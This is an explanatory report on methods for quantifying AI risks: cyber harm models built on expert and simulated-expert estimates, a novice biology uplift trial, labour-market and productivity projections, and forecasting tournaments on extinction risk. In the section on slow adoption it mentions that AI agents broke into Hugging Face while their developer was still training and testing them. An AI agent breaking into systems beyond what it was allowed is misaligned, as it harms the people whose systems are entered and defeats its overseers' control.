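Modelled expected harm was higher with late-2025 AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, ransomware against large firms and state espionage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more even than those in the estimates without AI, which lowers the mean even if the attackers haven't changed. Murray and colleagues think both causes contributed, so the drop is weak evidence that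 AI makes these attacks less harmful.

Other researchers have since applied the method to cyberattacks as a whole. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion in harm per year. They present the figure as an illustration, based on their own point estimates without a simulation. It is proportional to worldwide cybercrime losses, estimated at $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the added harm could range from about $14 billion to $136 billion.

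The figure also leaves out any help AI might give defenders. About 73% of the harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented three quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. SaferAI also leaves new defences out of its models because it thinks attackers adopt AI faster than defenders do.

### Methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering

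Engineers have used models like these for decades, in a method called probabilistic risk assessment. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme. Operators of nuclear plants use it to estimate how often a sequence of failures could damage a reactor's core. They begin with an event, such as a loss of power, and multiply its frequency by the chance that each safety system then fails.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. But if flooding disables both generators in one of every 1,000 outside power losses, flooding alone leaves the plant without any power once in 10,000 years. The numbers are invented, but they show why engineers look for events that can disable several safeguards at once.

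Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method to AI, and they explain why assessors can't simply copy the engineers' calculations. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network has no such parts. Its behaviour can also change with each update, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

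Their answer is to give up precise probabilities where there is no record of past failures. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This covers more kinds of harm than SaferAI's models, which follow nine narrow scenarios in detail, but the results are much coarser. Bands also widen quickly when multiplied. If two steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of both could be from 0.01% to 1%.

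Touzet and colleagues found that five industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) all combine probabilities with firm requirements for unacceptable events. Developers of today's AI systems can't easily guarantee that their systems meet such requirements, because a model's internal workings come from training rather than piece-by-piece design. Decisions about AI therefore have to rely on probability estimates where engineers in other industries could rely partly on a guarantee.

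### How errors compound

Suppose a model multiplies five estimates, each accurate to within a factor of two. If all five are twice the true value, the result is too high by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32.

Such bad luck is rare if the errors are independent, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. The errors in a product add up on a logarithmic scale, where five independent errors of the same size combine into one that is √5, or about 2.24, times as large as each. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 2^2.24, or about 4.7, at the same level of confidence as the individual factors.

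That second figure is too hopeful if the errors have a common cause. If ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors, the factor becomes

2^√(5 + 20ρ)

A correlation of only 0.2 raises the uncertainty from 4.7-fold to 8-fold. At 0.5 it is about 15-fold, and at 1 it reaches its maximum of 32-fold.

Several shared causes could make many of the estimates in the SaferAI models wrong at once. All the estimates of what AI adds depend on the same two benchmarks. If success on hacking puzzles is a weaker guide to success against real companies than the experts assumed, all those estimates will be too high. In each run of the simulation, Murray and colleagues draw every factor from the same expert's estimates, so that one person's optimism affects all the factors they multiply together. This method can't reveal an error that all the experts share. Such an error is especially likely with the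 simulated experts, since one language model produces the estimates for all five.

An assessor can check for this by changing the shared assumption and running the model again. For example, if the benchmarks might overstate capability, the assessor can lower all the estimates based on them by the same proportion. Changing one estimate at a time would miss most of the effect.

### Testing the link from benchmark to harm

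Few experiments have tested whether high benchmark scores translate into real help for people who might cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest in biology, a randomized trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

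The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). So few people succeeded that chance could have greatly affected the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large drop in success or a large increase.

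Other measures suggested that the language models gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated chance of some benefit was about 85%.

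The trial also shows how multiplying steps can mislead. The core sequence has three tasks, and 1.42 cubed is about 2.9, but Hong and colleagues' modelled estimate of the ratio for completing the whole sequence was only 1.32. The tasks were not independent, since participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus.

Before the trial, AI models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory problem-solving, so the weak results in the laboratory are an example of the evaluation gap. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for it. Experts write the test questions and use the right terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often made mistakes when working with DNA sequences. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Many participants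 may also have used the models poorly, and 40% of those who had them never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which counts against low use as the main explanation.

Biology experts and skilled forecasters had expected language models to more than double the share of people who completed the sequence, from 12% to 27%. The forecast for people with language models was five times the actual rate, and the forecast for people without them was nearly twice as high as it should have been. The AI-assisted values in SaferAI's models depend on similar judgements about a different field, and nobody has tested most of those values by experiment.

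The trial doesn't settle how much newer models would help. Even for mid-2025 models, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. Models have improved since then, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, or applying it to models with added tools, such as links to automated laboratory equipment. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials. Someone without them would face further obstacles, which an AI system that explains procedures well might do little to remove.

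Repeating such a trial for every new model is impractical. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that leading models change from week to week, while a large trial can take months. It proposes using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to how much models actually help people, estimating that help from each new model's scores, and running trials only as spot checks or when the estimate is worryingly high. This would be much faster, but researchers need results from several generations of models to fit that relationship, and a single trial with an uncertain result gives them only one imprecise data point.

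### False precision

A common criticism of these models is that they turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. A reader may remember "$102 million" and forget that it depends on a count of criminal groups that ranges from 1 to 40. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores" and notes that a single risk may consist of many interacting scenarios rather than one dominant one. A model also covers only the attacks that someone has listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles even with a known type of attack if it does not yet happen. The number of attackers without AI is then zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero.

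Supporters of publishing numerical estimates argue that the numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two experts may both call a risk "high" for completely different reasons, but if one expects 12 criminal groups and the other 60, they know to investigate that difference.

The ransomware figures support this reply. In the hand calculation above, the high end of the range was about 50 times the low end. If researchers knew there were exactly ten groups, the high end would be only about 7 times the low end. If they instead knew the exact damage per attack, it would still be about 40 times the low end. Research money would therefore be better spent on counting the groups than on measuring the damage.

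When Murray and colleagues tested which factor contributed most to the uncertainty in their nine models, no single factor dominated. Comparisons between factors within a model are also more reliable than the model's total, because an error that affects every factor changes the total much more than the ranking. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and suggest using the models to set priorities.

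Some conclusions hold across the whole range of estimates. Anterola and colleagues compare their figures with $1 billion, the level of property damage from a single incident that a California law treats as catastrophic. Their estimate of harm from public access exceeds $1 billion even when they use the lowest estimate of cybercrime losses. For access limited to vetted customers, whether harm exceeds that threshold depends on which estimate they use, so they make no strong claim. The comparison is loose because the law concerns a single event, while most of their total comes from many small crimes over a year. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to produce a figure.

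One sign that a risk model has failed is that estimated harm falls as the AI system becomes more capable. Some of the simulated experts' estimates did fall for harder tasks. The benchmarks also have to remain difficult. In late 2025 the best systems solved little more than half of Cybench, but Anterola and colleagues report that the figure has since reached about 93%. A factor that depends on Cybench can therefore hardly rise further, however capable the next AI system is. Anterola and colleagues replaced Cybench with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts.

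The strongest check is to compare the model's figures with what criminals later do. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated that about 18 groups would carry out this kind of ransomware attack once AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. As systems approach that level, police records and insurance claims could show whether the number of groups is growing as predicted.

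## Projecting effects on work and the economy

SaferAI's ransomware model depends on what about ten criminal groups do, whereas AI's effects on jobs and incomes come from decisions by millions of employers. Governments and payroll companies already record the results of those decisions, so a forecast for next year can extend a measured trend. A ten-year forecast requires a model of how the economy uses AI, and a thirty-year forecast also requires that model to stay accurate while AI changes the economy.

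### Young workers in exposed jobs

Some of the most current figures come from the US payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

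Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, since young workers in the most exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before.

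Total employment in this age group fell by 1.9%, not 19%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

A gap between two groups can also count the same person twice. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and AI leads ten newcomers to take a less exposed job instead of an exposed one. Exposed occupations then employ 90 young people and less exposed ones employ 110, an 18% gap, although nobody is out of work. This probably explains little of the real gap. Employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 5–16% in every age group, with no clear pattern by age, so young people don't seem to have crowded into them.

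The ADP payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. It includes few small firms and has a larger share of workers in exposed occupations than the national workforce does. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

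### Rival explanations

Exposed occupations differ from other occupations in many ways besides AI. More of the people in them have degrees, and more of them can work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much of the gap remains after allowing for such differences. Their estimates compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25:

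| Differences allowed for | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it is consistent with both a gap as large as the original and no gap at all.

Education is the hardest of the three to interpret. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the smaller estimate would be better. But language models are good at textbook knowledge, so the jobs with a high share of graduates may simply be the ones where AI can replace beginners. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, 9 and 18 points, as a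 range. More payroll data would make each estimate more precise but would not show which one to use, because the disagreement is about causation.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work gives employers a reason to prefer experienced people, because junior staff need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, both of which are harder at a distance. They used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations that are more exposed to AI also tend to be easier to do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

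Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, each considered alone, predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. An increase of two standard deviations in either, from well below average to well above it, went with a drop of around 5 percentage points by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors, which is better evidence than a rating of which jobs could be remote.

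The timing also counts against AI as the only cause. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter article on the study, notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z's Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) reports Federal Reserve Bank of New York research linking jobs that people can do remotely to as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

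Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The employment gap also appears among jobs that are hard to do from home, where the more exposed occupations include bank tellers and receptionists. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use the chatbot Claude to do a task for them rather than to help them do it, a pattern that remote work doesn't obviously explain.

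Neither side has ruled out the other's explanation. A hidden factor that explained 5–9% of the remaining variation in both exposure and hiring would be enough to erase Lambert and Schindler's remote-work effect. That effect is more robust than the AI effect, which a factor explaining 1–3% would erase, but 5–9% is still not a high threshold. Lambert and Schindler studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and they say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

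Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which the US central bank began raising in March 2022. Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the gap in the table. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

A reversal of the pandemic boom can explain only part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned relative employment to its 2018–2019 level by about November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

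### Studies of who uses AI

Exposure ratings describe what AI could do in a job, whether or not anyone there uses it. Other researchers compare people who use AI with people who don't. Lambert and Schindler describe a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records. They found little effect on earnings or hours worked two years after ChatGPT's release. Surveys in other countries have also found widespread use of AI with little reported effect on employment.

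These studies measure adoption directly, but they can also miss effects on employment. Young people's employment has fallen mainly because firms are hiring less, and people a firm never hired do not appear among its employees. Firms that adopt AI early may also have already been growing faster, which would hide any jobs they cut. Employers might stop recruiting juniors because they expect AI to do the work in a few years, so AI could reduce hiring even at firms that hardly use it.

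Measures of adoption also depend on whom researchers ask. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they use AI, while other surveys ask workers. If ten firms with 1,000 employees each use AI and ninety firms with ten employees each do not, 10% of firms have adopted AI, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. The Census survey is useful for tracking AI's spread among businesses, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues count it among the sources that can't track young workers in exposed jobs, because those sources either don't collect the necessary details or aren't precise enough.

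### Acemoglu's calculation

Forecasts for the next decade mostly concern productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, used a formula with only two terms:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

It comes from Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that holds when changes are small. If a task takes up 5% of all spending and its cost falls by 10%, the economy saves 0.5%. Acemoglu filled in the two terms as follows:

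1. AI could do or greatly speed up about 19.9% of the work in the economy, and using it would be profitable for 23% of that work. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%.
2. Early studies of call-centre workers and of people doing writing tasks suggested an average saving of 27% on labour. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%.

The product, 0.046 × 0.144, is about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% per year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI.

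The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Acemoglu's value | New value | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 19.9% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Share of that work where AI is profitable | 23% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three together | | | 8.5% |

Together, the changes multiply the answer by 13, though no single one has a dramatic effect. Researchers have proposed or used all of these values. The 23% figure is especially weak, because it comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues and provides little evidence of how profitable language models will be.

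Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used the 40% in the first row. He and Acemoglu started from the same task ratings, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, and most of the difference between their figures comes from how they read one category. Eloundou and colleagues defined it as tasks where AI could do 50–90% of the work and gave it a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half the work. That was below his cut-off, so he left the category out. Arnon used the original definition and counted those tasks at 70%.

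Arnon uses a curve for how quickly firms adopt AI to project that productivity will be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The yearly gain peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fades, because firms eventually run out of tasks that today's kind of AI can do profitably.

### Larger estimates from the same formula

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's 19.9% but drops the reduction for profitability and replaces the 27% saving with a 175% productivity gain, which extends the trend from experiments in which people worked with successive models. Multiplying these figures by labour's 57% share of costs gives about 20% over ten years. But the formula calls for a saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for the same work, and using 64% in the formula gives about 7%. The difference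 between extra output and saved cost hardly matters for gains as small as Acemoglu's.

Other recent estimates are also far above his. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic applied the same framework to Claude usage data and got 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points per year. The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025) estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries most exposed to AI. According to *AI and Future Growth* (2026), the top of that range requires AI to spread as fast as mobile phones did and to gain new abilities, while slow adoption lowers the estimate to 0.2 to 0.4 points. Labour productivity in the G7 grew by an average of 0.6% per year from 2014 to 2023, so the fastest scenario would roughly triple that rate.

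Comparisons between these figures are approximate because the OECD range is for labour productivity (output per worker or per hour), which also rises when firms buy more equipment. *Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier OECD paper, gives 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points for the productivity measure Acemoglu uses and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. The choice of measure therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.5, much less than the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the others.

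AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts of extra annual growth that range from 0.1% to 30%. Acemoglu's formula cannot produce a figure near the top of that range, whatever the inputs. Even if AI could do every task, was always profitable to use and needed no labour, the formula would give a gain of about 53% over ten years, or 4.4% per year. A forecast of 30% must therefore rest on a different model of the economy.

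### When the structure of the economy changes

Acemoglu's formula covers only tasks that exist today. In earlier work with Pascual Restrepo, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes, he argued that automation removes people from some tasks while new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. A list of office tasks from 1980 would have included a lot of typing and no website maintenance. Forecasters have no way to estimate the savings on work that does not yet exist. Arnon acknowledges that his projection leaves out new tasks, new products and changes in quality, which could get worse.

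The formula also becomes unreliable if AI takes over most work. It treats each additional percentage point of automated work as equally valuable, but this fails when tasks depend on one another. Imagine an economy that needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI that does its share of them instantly and for free. People then have to do only the rest, and output can grow until they are fully occupied:

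| Share of work done by AI | Largest possible output, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Going from 0% to 9% automation raises the limit by a tenth, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Economists who expect slow growth and those who expect explosive growth can therefore accept the same arithmetic and disagree only about whether AI will remain unable to do some tasks. In real economies, people can partly substitute one task for another, so the limits are less strict than in the table.

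In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) allow more of the economy's structure to change. In their model, AI takes over some of the work in office and professional jobs, and the people it displaces need time to find other occupations. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI if they assume modest change, 8.3% higher if they assume substantial change, and 32% higher if they assume extreme change. They attach no probabilities to the three scenarios.

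In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15% per year. Nearly one in five workers in those jobs is unemployed. Wages in those jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34% higher. Labour's share of national income, an input that Acemoglu's formula treats as constant, falls from 60% to 45% within a few years.

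Korinek and colleagues acknowledge their model's limits. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. It also leaves out financial crises and the further job losses that occur when unemployed people spend less, so the extreme scenario could understate the disruption. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, though anyone can change the model's assumptions.

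The last structural change is faster research, which would raise the growth rate itself. Acemoglu's formula gives a one-time gain, after which growth returns to its old rate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a mild change, such as more computing in scientific research, could double productivity growth. Even a correct forecast of the one-time gain would then miss most of the effect. If growth doubled from the G7's recent 0.6% to 1.2%, productivity would be about 6% higher after ten years and 20% higher after thirty.

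Economists disagree about how likely this is. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Anthropic Institute paper, has argued that the research steps AI cannot improve will hold back the rest. In the paper's model, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, partly because laboratories still need people for physical work. But the model leaves out some ways better AI could help build better AI, so Korinek and colleagues regard their figure as a likely lower bound. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI may already be helping to build better AI there, but one company is too little evidence to show how far the process would spread to the rest of science.

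### Whether slow adoption gives time to observe

If large effects took decades to arrive, forecasters could correct their models along the way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk on his 2025 essay with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, the development of useful products, and their diffusion through society. He stresses the big gap between models and products. The final stage, in which people have to change how they work, takes longest.

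A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the three stages with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when most firms adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think most advances in generative AI so far are inventions. They conclude that societies will have time to notice problems and respond, and they prefer policies that build resilience over ones that depend on predicting a particular disaster.

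Evidence from past technologies supports part of this argument. Arnon finds that 40–50% of workers were using a major new technology, such as the personal computer or the internet, by the end of its first decade, and that adoption then slowed. Generative AI is spreading somewhat faster. About 26% of US workers used it for work in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which the figure is close to half. But someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, so these figures are compatible with slow change in how firms operate.

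*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects would not make AI an ordinary technology, because a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. If AI's transformation does, the history of computers and electricity may be a good guide to only the first few years.

AI agents could also shorten the final stage. A factory that switched from steam to electricity had to buy motors and eventually rearrange the building. An agent can use the software an office already has, and a developer can run another copy as soon as it has the computing power. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents by 62% in one month of 2026, but they are unusually keen and skilled users. Other organisations still have to decide which records an agent may see, who checks its work and who is liable for its mistakes. Agents that are reliable only on short tasks, and succeed half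 the time on long ones, need a lot of checking. The argument for faster diffusion would be much stronger if agents spread as quickly in hospitals, banks and government offices as they have among programmers.

Slow adoption does not protect against harms that need only a few users. A few criminal groups are enough for ransomware attacks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while their developer was still training and testing them. Slow adoption may also limit economic effects less in research, because a handful of AI companies could speed up progress for everyone even if most firms still used AI only to draft emails. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is therefore much more convincing for unemployment or wages than for cyberattacks.

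Having time to observe AI's effects is also less useful if observers can't agree on what they see. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, economists with millions of payroll records still dispute how much of one employment gap is due to AI. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027. They note that the muted effects so far fit either a small change or the beginning of a large one, so data from 2026 hardly help an assessor choose between them.

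### How long a projection holds

An assessor can estimate roughly how long a projection will stay credible by listing the factors it holds constant, then asking how soon a plausible change in one of them would double or halve the result. The periods in the table are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Projection | What must stay fixed | Credible for | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
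| The employment gap for young workers keeps widening | How employers recruit, and which jobs are exposed | About a year | The gap stops growing, or appears among older workers |
| Tasks affected times cost savings | The list of tasks, labour's share of income, the pace of research | Six to eight years if AI improves quickly, ten or more if it does not | Labour's share falls steadily, or savings on ordinary tasks far exceed 27% |
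| Growth over several decades | Which tasks only people can do, and how research works | No period that anyone can defend | Robots do varied physical work cheaply, or research speeds up across many fields |

The employment gap grew by 4 points in 11 months. At that pace, it would reach about 23% by June 2027 and about 41% by June 2031. The one-year projection is reasonable whether AI or remote work is the main cause, because neither is likely to disappear within a year, but the five-year projection depends entirely on which it is. If employers have already adjusted to remote work, the gap could level off well before 2031. If AI is responsible and keeps improving, the gap could grow faster and reach people in their thirties, and AI might also affect the less exposed jobs that serve as the comparison.

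How long Acemoglu's calculation holds depends mainly on how fast the saving on labour grows. If the saving doubled from 27% to 54%, the calculated effect would double too. Arnon expects the saving to rise from about 25% to 40% over several decades, so on his forecast the calculation would hold for its full ten years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* projects that productivity gains will reach 175% within a decade. A 54% saving corresponds to a productivity gain of about 117%. Gains would reach that level after about six years if they rose by the same amount each year, and after nearly eight if they rose by the same percentage. An assessor who can't choose between the two papers should use the shorter period and repeat the workplace studies with new models before it ends.

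## Asking experts for probabilities

Some questions about AI have too little data for a projection. An assessor can still ask experts for probabilities and combine their answers, which is called expert elicitation. SaferAI used it to estimate how much AI helps ransomware gangs. The answers are judgements, and they depend heavily on whom the organisers ask and how they word the questions.

### How organisers collect judgements

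A typical procedure has five steps:

1. The organisers write a question precise enough that anyone could later check the answer.
2. Each expert gives a probability alone.
3. The experts exchange their reasons, and often their numbers.
4. Each expert revises the estimate in private.
5. The organisers combine the final estimates, usually by taking the median.

Experts give their private estimates before the discussion because people in a discussion drift towards the views of whoever speaks early or is most senior. If nine experts copy a tenth, the organisers have only one independent estimate. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022), which reviews earlier research, treats the danger of groupthink and the need for independent forecasts as well established.

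"Will AI cause a disaster?" is too vague a question for experts to assign a probability to. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* gives the definitions that one group of organisers used in 2022: a catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that such clear-cut questions leave out much of the messiness of real situations. Under the 2022 definitions, for example, a gradual loss of human influence that killed nobody would count as neither.

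The method used to combine experts' answers can change the result severalfold. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The median is 3% and the mean is 12.8%. If the most worried expert had answered 11% instead of 50%, the median would still be 3%, but the mean would fall to 5%. The median is therefore less sensitive to one extreme answer. But if the assessor thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct figure, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 50% adds 10 percentage points by itself.

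### Calibration and the Brier score

Once the outcomes are known, organisers can check how good the forecasts were. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they rate at 30% happen about 30% of the time. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

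In this invented example, three people forecast the same 20 events, six of which happen:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for every event | Yes | 0.21 |
| B | 50% for ten events, five of which happen, and 10% for the other ten, one of which happens | Yes | 0.17 |
| C | 90% where B gave 50%, and 10% for the rest | No | 0.25 |

B scores better than A by giving the likelier events higher probabilities than the others. C separates them equally well but is so overconfident that answering 50% every time would have earned the same score.

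The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers used past accuracy to find unusually good forecasters. In 2011 they entered a four-year contest run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), they put the top 2% of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams that beat even the intelligence agencies' own analysts.

Those questions concerned geopolitics and economics over a year or two. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to estimating the risk of human extinction, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

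### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and Tetlock then helped to run a tournament designed around these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held it from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast first alone, then in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed groups. They debated 59 questions, and most spent dozens of hours on them.

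The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. For questions about distant years, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will answer. The method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to predict one another's answers than to look for the truth.

These were the median probabilities for events before 2100:

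| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

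Discussion did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, observe that this would be puzzling if people had weighed the evidence as Bayesians should. It is less puzzling if they looked for support for what they already believed and events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The second explanation fits the finding that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

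The 3% figure is also a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The briefing material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, which could have pulled answers towards 5%. Some participants later complained of careless forecasts, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

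### What the first results settled

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 items had known outcomes (most of the 59 questions had several parts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Four concerned AI, and in each case the table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
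|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
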